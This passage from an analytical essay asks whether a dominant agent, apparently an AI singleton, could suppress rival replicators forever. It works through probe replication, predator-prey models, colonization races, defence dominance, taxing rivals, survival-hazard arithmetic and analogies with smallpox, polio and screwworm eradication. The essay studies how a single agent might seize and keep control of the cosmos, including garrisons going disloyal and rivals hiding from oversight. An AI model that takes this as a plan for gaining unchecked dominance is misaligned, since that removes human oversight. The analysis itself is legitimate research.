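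The same difficulty affects the proposals in Ellery's *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022). If every probe makes two more in each generation and keeps working, 24 generations produce 424 billion probes, more than enough for every star. Ellery argues that so few generations leave little room for evolution, and that error-correcting codes can eliminate even that. He would also limit how many times a probe can copy itself, and store its control programs in read-only memory so that it can't learn to bypass its instructions. But a garrison could not stop after 24 generations. Ellery also says that probes must be able to adapt to unfamiliar star systems, and a garrison facing intelligent rivals would have to adapt far more.

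Tipler's side has the stronger argument about copying errors. Neither side said much about probes that copy themselves perfectly but change their aims because of what they learn.

### Whether hunters eliminate their prey

In 2005, Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that mutation might limit the probes by itself. Some probes would turn into predators, because taking another probe apart is probably the cheapest way to get parts, and the predators would keep the total number low. Forgan tested this idea in a model of 500 stars. At each star, the numbers of prey R and predators P change according to

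dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − aRP

dP/dt = cRP − mP

where b is the growth rate of the prey, K is the largest number of prey the star can support, a is the rate at which predators kill, c is the rate at which they turn kills into new predators, and m is their death rate. Both kinds of probe also travel between neighbouring stars.

In Forgan's standard case, each star can support 20,000 prey. The populations balance at 1,000 prey and about 430 predators per star, so predators remove 95 percent of the prey that could live there. They stop there because they depend on prey for parts, and when prey become scarce, predators die faster than they reproduce. Forgan varied the prey's growth rate, the number each star could support and the amount of travel between stars. Some runs settled down and others kept oscillating, often in cycles of about nine million years, but large numbers of prey survived. *Lotka-Volterra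 Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) criticises several of Forgan's assumptions but still concludes that predators can't explain why we see no probes.

A dominant agent could supply its hunters itself, so they would not have to live off their prey. If it keeps the number of hunters constant, the prey decline towards zero whenever aP is greater than b. With Forgan's figures, this takes just over 450 hunters per star, only about 5 percent more than the prey could feed. The agent would want a larger margin, because prey die out very slowly near the threshold. It would also have to keep the hunters in place afterwards, because more prey could arrive from other stars. Forgan's result is therefore a good reason not to rely on hunters that feed themselves, but it gives little reason to think that eradication is impossible.

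Wiley raises the separate problem that hunters have to catch their prey. Probes spread outwards from their home star as fast as they can. Hunters that appear later, behind the frontier, travel no faster and also have to stop to build copies, so they never catch the leading probes. Hunters that appear on one side of the expansion can keep probes out of the region beyond them, which Wiley calls a "predator shadow", but they can't stop probes heading the opposite way from reaching the edge of the galaxy. An agent could therefore contain a spreading rival only if it already had hunters ahead of the rival's probes on every side.

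### The race for empty space

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, considers space colonization that nobody controls. He assumes that colonists want different things, that each colony decides for itself, and that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star system, so whoever lands first gets it. Under these assumptions, the colonists at the frontier will eventually be those whose ancestors moved fastest, whatever those ancestors cared about.

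Let x be the distance from one colony to the next and T the time between founding the two. The settlers who end up at the frontier are those with the highest possible average speed,

x/T, subject to G ≥ 1

where G is the average number of ships from one colony that survive to reach the next. Waiting longer allows a colony to build more ships, but slows its descendants down. At the highest sustainable speed G is exactly 1, so a colony may launch a huge number of ships of which, on average, one survives.

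Small differences in patience have large effects. Suppose colonies are 10 light years apart and ships travel at a tenth of light speed. One group spends 50 years building at each star before it moves on, and another spends 40. After 10,000 light years, the hastier group is 10,000 years ahead and has taken all the best systems along the way. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind inherit the same preferences, so they hurry after the frontier instead of building something that lasts.

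Sagan and Newman expected selection to work the other way, with aggressive civilisations destroying themselves before they could settle much of the galaxy. Even if most do, the settlement race Hanson describes requires only that one group of fast settlers survive.

The race may be weaker than Hanson's model implies. In the 1998 thread *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Wei Dai suggested that the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders of regions, and that the interiors might remain largely untouched. Hanson doubted that this would last long. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection has many generations to act on. If ships can cross very long distances in one flight, colonists might settle a whole region in a few generations.

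If one agent settles everything first, Hanson's assumptions no longer hold. Its colonies share the same goals, they don't decide for themselves, and no system is left unclaimed. Hanson accepted this exception in *Re: Evolution*, a 2003 mailing-list post, where he wrote that nobody can take over evolution in the long run "short of a unified control over the universe". Hanson (2008) similarly holds that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

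The agent still has to reach new systems before its rivals do. Suppose its frontier advances at 9 percent of light speed, and 1,000 years later a rival leaves the same place at 10 percent. The rival overtakes the frontier 9,000 years into its journey, 900 light years from home. Garrisons would make this harder, since the rival could not safely stop for fuel or repairs in any system the agent already held. But a rival that could make the whole journey in one flight would find empty systems beyond the frontier.

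Forethought thinks a dominant institution may have to prevent unauthorised space travel. Such travel would probably stop being a danger once the institution had sent out its own settlers and controlled all the resources within reach. Doing this in our galaxy alone would take about a million years at a tenth of light speed.

Faster ships would shorten the dangerous period and might not need much energy. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output could send small spacecraft at close to light speed to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each craft would carry an AI and tiny robots that could build an industrial base, including radio telescopes to receive further instructions. A rival that left even a year later could hardly overtake them. An agent could claim space quickly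 and decide later what to do with it, which would remove most of the advantage of Hanson's hastier colonists.

### Attack and defence

Reaching a star system first matters much more if the first arrivals can keep it. MacAskill suggests that star systems may be "defense-dominant", meaning that holding one is much easier and takes far fewer resources than conquering it. If so, the first division of space could last indefinitely, apart from trades and gifts. But defenders' advantages have always been temporary, as he admits. New weapons eventually overcame castles and trenches, so a permanent advantage would have to withstand every future invention.

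Strong defences would protect the agent's rivals as well as the agent.

| Situation | If attack is easier | If defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| A rival has built up a system the agent missed | The agent can still destroy it | The rival keeps it |
| A garrison turns disloyal | Its neighbours can destroy it, but it may destroy them first | It keeps its system but can't take others |
| Fast settlers arrive first | Stronger latecomers can take over | The fast settlers keep what they reach |
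| The agent meets an equally strong civilisation | The outcome is hard to predict | Both keep their territory |

The agent does best if newcomers are easy to destroy and established systems are hard to conquer. This is plausible, because a newly landed rival has had no time to build defences. But it helps the agent only where the agent is already established. A rival left undisturbed for a few centuries would also be hard to conquer.

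A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, which summarises MacAskill's paper, asked whether several undying institutions with conflicting values would fight until natural selection took over again. They might if attack is easier than defence, and Bostrom worries about this kind of selection among rival powers. But if defence is much easier, none can eliminate another, and they have little left to compete for once all the empty space is taken.

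### Aliens and isolated galaxies

An alien civilisation may already be powerful when the agent meets it. The agent can't watch it grow in real time, because light from a civilisation a billion light years away shows it as it was a billion years ago. If the aliens set out from that distance at 99 percent of light speed, they would arrive only about ten million years after the light from their departure, ignoring the expansion of space.

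Forethought cites a 2022 analysis by T. Cook and expects the first sighting of another civilisation to be billions of years away, even on assumptions that make aliens fairly common. Aliens are therefore a weak objection to the claim that an agent could stay dominant for millions of years. Over longer periods, the agent can keep its territory if defence is easier than attack, though it can't control evolution on the aliens' side of the border. Forethought doesn't try to predict the result if conquest is possible.

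Much later, the expansion of space should make contact between groups of galaxies impossible. Forethought cites a prediction by the philosopher Toby Ord that in about 150 billion years, travellers will be able to reach only the few dozen galaxies nearest to them. An institution that was the only power in such a group by then would never face outside interference again, however strong the weapons elsewhere. It could no longer help its former colonies in other groups, or be harmed if they changed. New rivals could still arise within its own group, where a message between large galaxies might take millions of years.

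## What suppression costs the agent

An agent that keeps a garrison at every star and inspects every new program has fewer resources for everything else. It also loses whatever the replicators it destroys would have invented. Several writers think such losses would eventually bring the agent down, even if no rival was strong enough to hurt it at the start.

### Stagnation

Blocking every dangerous variant might require a static society, which Bostrom calls a "fossilized world". Such a society would be undesirable, and it would also be fragile because it couldn't improve its detectors and weapons.

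Destroying replicators early doesn't require as complete a ban, but the agent still loses new ideas to false alarms and strict verification. It tends to refuse the newest and strangest programs, so it loses a larger share of its inventions than of its programs overall.

A related argument holds that a singleton without internal competition may become dysfunctional. Competition eliminates inefficient departments and exposes mistaken beliefs, so an agent that suppresses it everywhere has to discover its own failures some other way. Proponents of this argument point out that today's most powerful societies are not the ones that control their members most strictly.

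In *Will World Government Rot?*, Robin Hanson collects evidence of decay. Biospheres and industries with many competing firms tend to accumulate innovations, but most of the individual things inside them decline. Organisms age, older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. Industries with only a few large firms innovate much less. Hanson also cites a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues showing that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged. He leaves open whether a world government would be more like a biosphere or an old firm.

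Old firms become sluggish, but Hanson notes that they don't seem more likely to fail than young ones. A dominant agent could likewise grow sluggish and still survive for a long time.

Decay is easiest to see in software. Each hurried change links parts that used to be separate, which makes the next change harder, until the owners give up and write a new system from scratch. If an agent has 1,000 parts and any of them can affect any other, it has 499,500 pairs that could interact badly. If it arranges the parts in 100 groups of ten that interact only as wholes, the number falls to 9,450. Hanson wonders whether keeping a world government simple and modular in this way would be enough.

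An agent can also rebuild itself, much as the emperor Justinian had Roman law simplified and restructured. This should be easier for an agent that stores tested originals of its parts than for an empire, but the agent's goals might change each time it rebuilds.

Hanson's later worry is almost the opposite. He invented futarchy, a form of government in which people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them, and he thinks it could make large governments far more competent. *Dangers of Competent Governance* argues that stronger governments would reduce the competition that keeps cultures adapted to their circumstances. Some places would then decline faster and others would recover, depending on the goals they chose, and Hanson expects this variety to be useful in the long run. A single world government would remove that variety by choosing one set of goals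 for everyone, so if it chose badly, no other society would be doing better.

*Beware Competent World Govt* describes a world futarchy that aims to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents. Such a government might be very good at preventing rivals and still let its culture drift until the population shrank "comfortably toward extinction". A digital agent would not die out for lack of children, but even if it suppressed rivals well, it could neglect something else that it needs and never measures.

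### A job that never ends

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, argues that an agent would have to keep growing more intelligent even after it had defeated everyone. The essay mainly disputes the idea that a superintelligence could go on pursuing a pointless goal, such as making paperclips. A mind with that goal has to work out again what counts as a paperclip every time its picture of the world changes. Lumpenspace thinks that, in hard enough competition, it would lose to minds that value intelligence and power for their own sake, because they don't have this extra work.

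Lumpenspace argues that a paperclip maker would still need to do a great deal of thinking even if it won once and then set out to stop anyone else from competing. It would have to watch for new threats, manage the solar system, repair itself, police its descendants, and prepare for dangers it can't fully model.

That is true, but the agent's goal need not change, because it can become more intelligent in order to go on making paperclips. Lumpenspace anticipates this reply and argues that selection will still favour minds that want intelligence for its own sake. But selection needs competitors, and an agent that successfully suppresses its rivals has none outside itself. Lumpenspace partly accepts this, writing that the argument would be much less comforting if a singleton fixed a narrow goal before selection could act on it.

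How much intelligence the agent needs also depends on its smartest rival. If it prevents anyone else from building a mind above a certain level, policing outsiders stays about equally hard over the centuries. The intelligence it needs grows without limit only if rivals can improve in secret or the agent keeps making its own descendants more capable.

People disagree about how much energy and time it would take to police those descendants. On one optimistic view, an advanced agent could check a successor using about a joule of energy. Since it would be taking whole stars apart for power, it could easily check everything ten times. The reply is that checking gets harder as the minds involved become more capable. A superintelligence might need five minutes to check a mind like ours, and far longer to check another superintelligence.

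One reader of lumpenspace's essay doubted that intelligence would decide the outcome. Ants do very well without much of it, and easy digital copying might favour huge numbers of simple programs that change quickly and copy useful mechanisms from one another. Lumpenspace answered that ants aren't competing with us to rule the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. An agent could do the same to simple rivals, provided it was willing to disrupt everything else living there.

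### The comparison with empires

Another reader asked lumpenspace whether being a singleton might not be very hard. The largest organisations on Earth have controlled a growing share of its resources over time. If a stable singleton formed before anyone settled space, it would expand into places that are mostly alike. This similarity would reduce the work of suppression, because an agent that can use one garrison design at nearly every star has to develop it only once.

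Lumpenspace called this the strongest objection and answered it with historical examples. Rome, the Mongol khanate, the Aztec Empire and the British Empire each effectively controlled their own smaller world, and none of them escaped selection. At its height the British Empire was extremely inventive and helped to produce the Industrial Revolution. Then it stagnated and dissolved, and its former parts kept competing. Lumpenspace argued that a dominant agent likewise can either keep increasing its intelligence and its command of matter or stagnate and break up.

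The comparison with past empires shows that being the strongest power of the day isn't enough. But it is weak evidence about an agent whose largest rival is a thousandth of its size, because Britain had to deal with France, Germany and the United States, and Rome had powerful neighbours for most of its history. All these empires also ruled through officials who grew old and had ambitions of their own.

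The reader's historical trend toward larger organisations is no more reliable. Organisations may have grown mainly because everyone lives on one planet and can't leave. A commenter under *Beware Competent World Govt* also thinks the United Nations, the World Trade Organization, NATO and the European Union are already weakening.

### How much waste an agent can afford

Waste destroys an agent only if something else exploits it. In Bostrom's argument, a singleton can survive its lost productivity because it has no outside competitors. In the usual account of China and Europe, a united China stagnated after the fifteenth century while Europe's states competed and pulled ahead. This fits the argument well, because stagnation harmed China most when European warships arrived. Without Europe, China might have stagnated for much longer with little harm.

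An agent can therefore afford to waste resources as long as it can still defeat the largest rival it might meet. As a formula, it needs

e(1 − s)A > dR

where A is the agent's total resources, s is the share it spends on watching and inspecting and so can't use in a fight, and e is the strength it gets from each remaining unit, compared with what the rival gets. R is the rival's resources, and d is how many times stronger an attacker must be than a defender to win.

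If an agent has a million units of resources, spends half of them on suppression, and uses the rest half as efficiently as a rival would, it has the fighting strength of a rival with 250,000 units. If an attacker must be ten times as strong as a defender, the agent can destroy rivals with up to 25,000 units. Without these losses, it could destroy rivals with up to 100,000.

A rival needs only two doublings to grow from 25,000 units to 100,000. Losing three quarters of its strength therefore leaves the agent two weeks less to act against a rival that doubles every week, and a little over three minutes less against Freitas's robots, if they double every 100 seconds. Even an agent that lost 99.9 percent of its strength would have only about ten fewer doublings in which to act. A dominant agent can thus waste most of its strength and still be able to destroy small newcomers.

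Half is probably also far too high for the fighting itself. A one-kilogram self-copying machine becomes about 1,000 tonnes of machines after 20 doublings, and a garrison big enough to destroy them would use a negligible part of a planet. Watching may take much more of the agent's resources, because it has to search an entire star system for hidden rivals.

Wasting resources on suppression becomes dangerous when the agent overlooks a slow-growing rival. If an agent that reinvests everything grows by 10 percent a year, one that uses half its resources for suppression might grow by 5 percent. A rival that began at a millionth of its size and reinvested everything would then catch up in about 300 years. An agent that already holds all the resources within reach is in less danger, since the rival can't grow much without taking some of them.

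Some rivals may also devote more of their resources to spreading than any agent with other interests would. Joe Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, imagines "locust-like" agents that care only about spreading. They would burn most of a galaxy's resources to reach the next one slightly sooner. An agent that wants those resources for something else would defeat its own purpose by copying them. It can't negotiate either, because a truce would give the locusts nothing they want, and they would enjoy an arms race.

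How much this matters depends on d. If defenders have a tenfold advantage, an agent with 250,000 units of strength can hold its territory against a rival with up to 2.5 million, but it can only destroy rivals with up to 25,000. A commenter on a talk by Carlsmith puts the chance that space conflict favours defenders at around 80 percent, and guesses that ignoring the locusts would lose about 20 percent of the future's value on average. Those odds are good for an agent that only wants to survive, but they mean that an agent trying to stop rivals from evolving probably could never remove any locusts it missed.

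The stagnation argument is much stronger if the losses accumulate. An agent a million times as strong as it needs to be can lose half its strength once and still be 500,000 times as strong as it needs to be. If it loses 1 percent of its remaining strength every year, the margin is gone in about 1,400 years. At a hundredth of that rate, the margin lasts about 138,000 years.

Competitors normally reveal this kind of decline, so an agent without any has to look for it deliberately. It could hold regular exercises against test rivals. It could also keep working copies of its old detectors and weapons and check whether the current ones still beat them. If they don't, an agent made of software can go back to the old ones and come close to restoring its earlier strength, which an empire can't do with the army it had 300 years ago.

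Having no competitors also lets the agent wait. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could put off settling space widely until it knew how to keep its colonies loyal. If it had a rival, it might lose everything by waiting.

### Taxing rivals instead of destroying them

Bostrom prefers taxes and subsidies to destruction partly because they waste less. He considers an outright ban crude even for replicators that could take over the resources of the agents he wants to protect, because some of them do valuable work more efficiently than anyone else. Taxing these replicators and subsidizing the protected agents would keep the replicators in the jobs where they are most valuable.

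The arithmetic is fairly simple. Let the dangerous kind grow at a rate b each year and the protected kind at a lower rate a. The agent takes a fraction τ of the dangerous kind's growth and gives it to the protected kind. If the dangerous kind holds a share x of all resources, the two grow equally fast when

b(1 − τ) = a + τbx/(1 − x)

If the dangerous kind grows at 10 percent and the protected kind at 6 percent, a 20 percent tax on the dangerous kind's growth leaves it with half of the total. A 30 percent tax leaves it with a quarter, and a 40 percent tax eventually leaves it with almost nothing. The balance is stable because, if the dangerous kind grows beyond its share, the same tax rate raises more money, and the larger subsidy helps the protected kind catch up.

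Bostrom doesn't think voluntary spending could replace the tax. A million people may all want conscious, playful beings to exist in the distant future, but each knows their own contribution would make almost no difference, so they spend the money on something else.

To collect the tax, the agent has to know how much each replicator produces. If the dangerous kind hides a third of its growth, a 30 percent tax takes only 20 percent of that growth, and the dangerous kind's share rises from a quarter to a half. Replicators that hide growth well will do better than the rest, so selection will favour evasion here too. But a replicator that complies with the tax can live openly, so it has less reason to hide than one that faces destruction.

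Taxation also works only on slow growth. To keep a program that doubles every week from outgrowing beings that grow by 6 percent a year, the agent would have to take about 99.8 percent of the program's growth, which is nearly a ban. If the agent collected the tax once a year, the program would have doubled 52 times before the first collection.

A more serious danger is that the agent ends up surrounded by large populations. Bostrom points out that other replicators can take a share of the wealth and still leave everyone richer by increasing the total. If they double the total from 100 units to 200 and the agent keeps 120, the agent is 20 percent richer than when it owned everything. But the others together have 80 units, and if attackers need a tenfold advantage, the agent can no longer destroy them once they unite. It would have to keep them divided or keep nearly all the weapons for itself.

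A kind of replicator that has been harmless for centuries may also become harmful when it already has billions of copies, some of them resistant to the agent's weapons. The copies may not need to fight. Bostrom worries that powerful groups of this sort could persuade governments to pass laws in their favour.

Eradication avoids these dangers by preventing the population from forming, but the agent has to find nearly every rival while it is small, strike quickly, and accept the damage from false alarms. If the agent instead taxes rivals and sets the tax too low, it can see their share rising in its accounts, often with decades left to correct the rate. Under eradication, it won't notice a rival it missed until that rival is large.

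Bostrom's proposal combines them, with separate tax codes for different kinds of agent and perhaps a ban on creating the most dangerous kinds. The agent could draw the line according to how quickly a kind can grow. If it can destroy a population of up to 25,000 units and needs a year to act, it can tolerate up to 12,500 units of a kind that doubles every year, but none of a kind that doubles every week.

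## What "indefinitely" requires

However cheap suppression is in any one year, the agent has to succeed at it for as long as new rivals can appear. Divide the future into periods, and let h_t be the chance that a rival escapes in period t if none has escaped before. The chance that no rival ever escapes is

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × (1 − h₃) × …

The product can approach zero even if every factor is very close to 1. If each hazard is below 1, the product stays above zero only when the hazards have a finite sum.

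Since 1 − h is never greater than e^(−h), the product is never greater than e^(−H), where H is the sum of all the hazards. If H is infinite, the product is zero. If H is finite, the hazards after some period add up to less than one half. The chance of an escape after that period can't exceed their sum, so an agent that survives until then has at least an even chance of lasting forever. It has some chance of surviving until then because only a finite number of periods come first.

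### Constant and falling hazards

An agent with a constant hazard of one in a million per year has a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years, a 0.005 percent chance of lasting ten million, and no chance of lasting forever. To be 90 percent sure of lasting a billion years, it needs a hazard of about 10⁻¹⁰ per year. If 1,000 rivals appear each year, it can miss only one in ten trillion of them.

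A falling hazard may or may not be enough to give the agent a chance of surviving indefinitely. If the hazards are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the agent's chance of having survived is 3/4 after one period, 2/3 after two and 5/8 after three, and it never falls below 1/2. If they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance after n periods is 1/(n + 1), which falls toward zero.

| Hazard in successive periods | No escape in 10 periods | In 1,000 | In a million | Ever |
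|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million every time | 99.999% | 99.9% | 37% | 0% |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 9% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0% |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 55% | 50.05% | 50.00005% | 50% |
| 1/100, 1/200, 1/400, … | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

An agent that starts badly and improves quickly can therefore outlast one that starts well and never improves.

### What makes the hazard rise or fall

The hazard is roughly the supply rate times the miss probability, so the agent can reduce it by lowering either. Verified software and guarded resources reduce the supply, but expansion increases it. If the agent expands through space at a steady speed, the volume it occupies grows as the cube of time, and the number of new rivals per year may grow equally fast. In that case, the total number of rivals it has faced rises 16-fold each time its age doubles. To have any chance of lasting for ever, the agent must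 keep cutting its miss probability by a factor of more than 16 with every doubling. Once it stops expanding and the supply levels off, a factor of more than two is enough.

Learning can lower the miss probability. Forethought points out that whenever an institution notices a mistake, it can adapt to make similar mistakes less likely. Suppose the agent's defences have 1,000 flaws, rivals eventually find every one, and the agent repairs each flaw after its first use. If each flaw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being so serious that its first use lets a rival escape, the agent has about a 90 percent chance of surviving all 1,000 discoveries. If it survives them, its defences have no flaws left and it can last forever.

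This works only if the number of flaws is finite. An agent that keeps redesigning itself keeps adding new ones, and new inventions can weaken a sound defence. Forethought expects inventions to stop causing upheaval at technological maturity, when every major technology has been invented. An agent that reached this point might eventually face no more surprises. But rivals that learned how to build the best possible weapons could then start out with them.

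The agent also has to notice its mistakes. If its detectors all miss the same kind of rival, it can't learn from the ones that get through, and the miss probability stops falling. The agent learns little from a long run of successes and may put less effort into its defences as a result.

### Not knowing the hazard

Nobody will know an agent's hazard exactly, and this uncertainty makes very long survival more likely than a single best estimate suggests. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the hazard is zero and a 50 percent chance that it is one in a million per year. The agent's chance of surviving is 68 percent over a million years and just over 50 percent over ten million, and it never drops below 50 percent. Using the average hazard of one in two million per year would wrongly put the chance of surviving ten million years below 1 percent.

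The same holds even if the hazard is not exactly zero, as long as the period is finite. Suppose the annual hazard is equally likely to be one in a thousand, a million, a billion or a trillion. The agent then has a 59 percent chance of lasting a million years, 34 percent of lasting a billion, and 9 percent of lasting a trillion. Almost all of that 9 percent comes from the possibility that the hazard is one in a trillion.

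A long record of survival is weaker evidence of permanence than it might seem. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that every hazard between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and then watches the agent survive n periods. The observer should now put the chance of an escape in the next period at 1/(n + 2), by a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. From n = 0 this gives 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the series that leaves no chance of lasting for ever. On this reasoning, an agent that has survived a million years has about an even chance of surviving another million.

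To justify more confidence than that, the observer needs a reason besides the record to think the hazard is zero or falling. That reason could come from understanding how the agent's defences work, or from knowing that no unguarded matter remains for a rival to use.

### A limited future

A constant hazard makes the agent's eventual failure certain only if the future is endless, and for replicators it may not be. Forethought expects usable resources to run out eventually, because of the second law of thermodynamics. Nothing can copy itself without usable energy, so the agent only has to last until then. If that takes a trillion years, an agent facing a constant hazard of about 10⁻¹³ per year has a 90 percent chance of lasting long enough.

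The agent also has to survive other dangers, including natural disasters. Forethought cites an estimate by Toby Ord that these have about a one in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity or permanently collapsing civilisation this century. That is about one in a million per year. If the risk stayed constant, the chance of avoiding both outcomes for a million years would be about 37 percent. Forethought argues that a civilisation of AI systems would be much safer. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are dangerous worldwide mainly because their dust can block the Sun for years, and machines could use nuclear power or stored energy instead of sunlight.

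An agent that stays on Earth faces an earlier deadline. The changing Sun will probably kill all complex life in one to two billion years and swallow the planet in seven or eight billion. To last longer, the agent has to settle other star systems, and then it faces the problem of keeping distant garrisons loyal.

### Recovering from an escape

A rival escapes when it grows too strong for the agent to destroy, but that can change if the agent develops a new weapon, or if the rival exhausts its local resources or splits into warring factions.

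If the agent recovers from an escape with probability r, the hazard of permanent defeat is h(1 − r). An agent that recovers 99 percent of the time lasts, on average, 100 times as long as one that never recovers. If the hazard is constant, it still has no chance of lasting forever, because 1 percent of an infinite cumulative hazard is also infinite.

Recovery helps more if the aim is to suppress evolution most of the time. Suppose periods of control last a million years on average, each escape takes 10,000 years to reverse, and the agent always recovers eventually. It is then in control 99 percent of the time. A different agent could also restore control. Forethought observes that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will eventually enter one. A disorderly world with a constant chance of producing a new dominant agent will therefore eventually produce one, just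 as an agent with a constant chance of losing control will eventually lose it.

However, 10,000 years is plenty of time for a rival to evolve and spread to places the agent doesn't know about. Each recovery also selects for rivals that resist or hide, so the next recovery may be harder. If the agent's purpose was to prevent a particular outcome, such as the loss of conscious beings, the damage may also be irreversible.

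### Smallpox and rinderpest

The nearest real examples of long-term suppression are campaigns against diseases and pests. Two of them completely stopped a virus from spreading in nature.

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. In 1978 the virus infected and killed a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The virus survives in two official collections, one in the United States and one in Russia.

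The last known outbreak of rinderpest, a viral cattle disease, was in Kenya in 2001. International agencies declared the disease eradicated in 2011, but several laboratories kept samples. The Pirbright Institute in England destroyed its large collection in 2019, but first recorded the viruses' genomes.

Both viruses had weaknesses that an intelligent rival would lack. Smallpox infected only people, usually caused an obvious rash, and left survivors immune. Rinderpest infected some wild animals, but it didn't persist in them for long once the cattle were vaccinated. Each virus also had a vaccine that worked against every strain, so the campaigns could find and break each chain of infection.

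Once smallpox was gone from nature, the risk of new natural infections fell to practically zero, and countries could stop vaccinating the public. The remaining risk comes from laboratories. Destroying the last samples would not remove it entirely, because a laboratory might be able to rebuild the virus. In 2018, Canadian researchers reported that they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. A dominant agent would have a similar problem with any rival whose design survives in someone's records.

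Eradicating smallpox also made any future escape of the virus more dangerous. Most people have never been vaccinated against it, so it would spread more easily than it did in 1977. Governments keep stocks of vaccine for this reason. An agent that dismantled its defences after destroying the last rival would similarly face a lower hazard but be less likely to recover if a new rival appeared.

### Polio

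The campaign against polio has shown that a weapon against rivals can produce new ones. When the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) began in 1988, wild poliovirus paralysed an estimated 350,000 children a year. Two of its three types are now extinct in nature, and the third, type 1, circulates continuously only in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

Polio has persisted in Afghanistan and Pakistan for years. Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports 42 cases in Afghanistan by 23 October, twice as many as in all of 2025. Afghan health authorities blame the return of many refugees from Pakistan. Pakistan had confirmed ten cases by late November, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 10th polio case of 2026* (2026), compared with 31 in 2025 (GPEI, *Polio This Week*, 2026). Together, the two countries had already matched the previous year's total of 52.

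Polio is harder to find than smallpox because most infections cause no symptoms. Only about one infection in 200 with wild type 1 poliovirus causes paralysis, so one reported case may represent hundreds of infected people. A country therefore can't safely vaccinate only the people around the known cases. Pakistan planned to vaccinate more than 45 million children in a single week in December, after a year with ten known cases. The cost of eradicating polio hasn't fallen in line with the number of cases.

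The oral vaccine contains live, weakened viruses that can spread from vaccinated children to others. This can protect people the campaign never reached. But where too few people are immune, the vaccine virus can keep spreading and mutating until it can cause paralysis again. According to Health Policy Watch's *Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan*, such outbreaks persist where routine vaccination is weak.

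Most vaccine-derived polio outbreaks involve type 2 virus. Wild type 2 was gone, so in 2016 countries removed that type from the routine oral vaccine to stop the vaccine from causing new outbreaks. Children born afterwards had less immunity to type 2, and vaccine-derived viruses that were still circulating spread among them. Health workers then had to fight the outbreaks with more live type 2 vaccine, which sometimes started new ones. *Polio Global update* (WHO, 2026) lists 396 cases of paralysis from vaccine-derived type 2 virus in 2023, 448 in 2024, 227 in 2025, and 65 by late July 2026. These outbreaks have paralysed far more children in recent years than the wild virus has.

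The decline since 2024 is encouraging, and many campaigns now use a redesigned type 2 vaccine that is less likely to regain its ability to cause disease. But detections continue. In one week in November 2026, GPEI listed vaccine-derived viruses from Kenya, Somalia, South Sudan and Uganda. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) sets targets of stopping wild polio in 2026 and type 2 vaccine-derived outbreaks by 2028. Pakistan's sewage samples were still testing positive for wild virus in late November, so the first target looks unachievable.

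An agent that fights replicators with hunters that copy themselves risks having the hunters evolve too. Hunters that can't reproduce would be safer, if the agent can build enough of them.

### Holding back the screwworm

Governments used hunters of this kind against the New World screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat the living flesh of cattle and other animals. They bred the flies in factories, sterilised them with radiation and released them in huge numbers. A female screwworm mates only once, so if she mates with a sterile male, she has no offspring.

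A simple model, which the entomologist Edward Knipling developed, shows how this works. If N is the number of wild males, the number in the next generation is

N′ = R × N × N/(N + cS)

where R is how many times the population would multiply without sterile flies, S is the number of sterile males, and c is how well a sterile male competes for mates compared with a wild one. The population shrinks only if

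N < cS/(R − 1)

Suppose a million wild males face nine million sterile ones that compete equally well, and R is 5. Over successive generations, the number of wild males falls to 500,000, then 132,000, 9,500 and 50, and the population dies out in the next generation. The method becomes more effective as the population shrinks, because each wild female is more likely to meet a sterile male. But if the sterile males are only a fifth as competitive, the same release lets the million wild males increase to 1.8 million. A steady supply of sterile flies therefore stops only invasions below a certain size, and that size falls if the quality of the flies falls.

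*Democrats’ and Republicans’ Screwworm Blame Spin* (FactCheck.org, 2026) reports that releases began in the 1950s and that the United States declared the screwworm eradicated in 1966. But large outbreaks continued through the 1970s, and the entomologist David Taylor thinks the country was not free of the fly until about 1980. The campaign then pushed the fly south through Mexico and Central America to the Darién, the narrow region where Panama meets Colombia.

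The governments involved maintained a permanent barrier of sterile flies in Panama rather than trying to eradicate the fly from South America. According to The Tico Times' *Flesh Eating Fly That Spread Through Costa Rica Has Reached Texas* (2026), a factory completed there in 2006 could produce up to 100 million flies a week. The US agriculture department estimated that the investment saved the American cattle industry $2.3 billion a year.

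The barrier failed in about 2022. Panama had been finding about 25 cases a year, but in 2023 it found more than 6,500. The fly had reached Costa Rica by the middle of that year and Nicaragua by March 2024. It reached Mexico in November 2024 and Texas in June 2026.

Experts disagree about why the barrier failed. Frias, Guerrero-Sanchez and Pfeiffer (2026), in *Of cattle and humans*, emphasise illegal cattle trafficking, the spread of ranching, and weaker monitoring during the coronavirus pandemic. Taylor and the insect geneticist Paul Kaiser suspect a problem with the sterile flies. The factory had bred the same strain for 16 years, although entomologists recommend replacing it at least every eight, and the flies may have become less attractive to wild ones. Kaiser points out that people had smuggled infested cattle into the Darién for years without the barrier failing, which is a good argument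 against smuggling as the only cause. But Taylor says his explanation is still only a suspicion.

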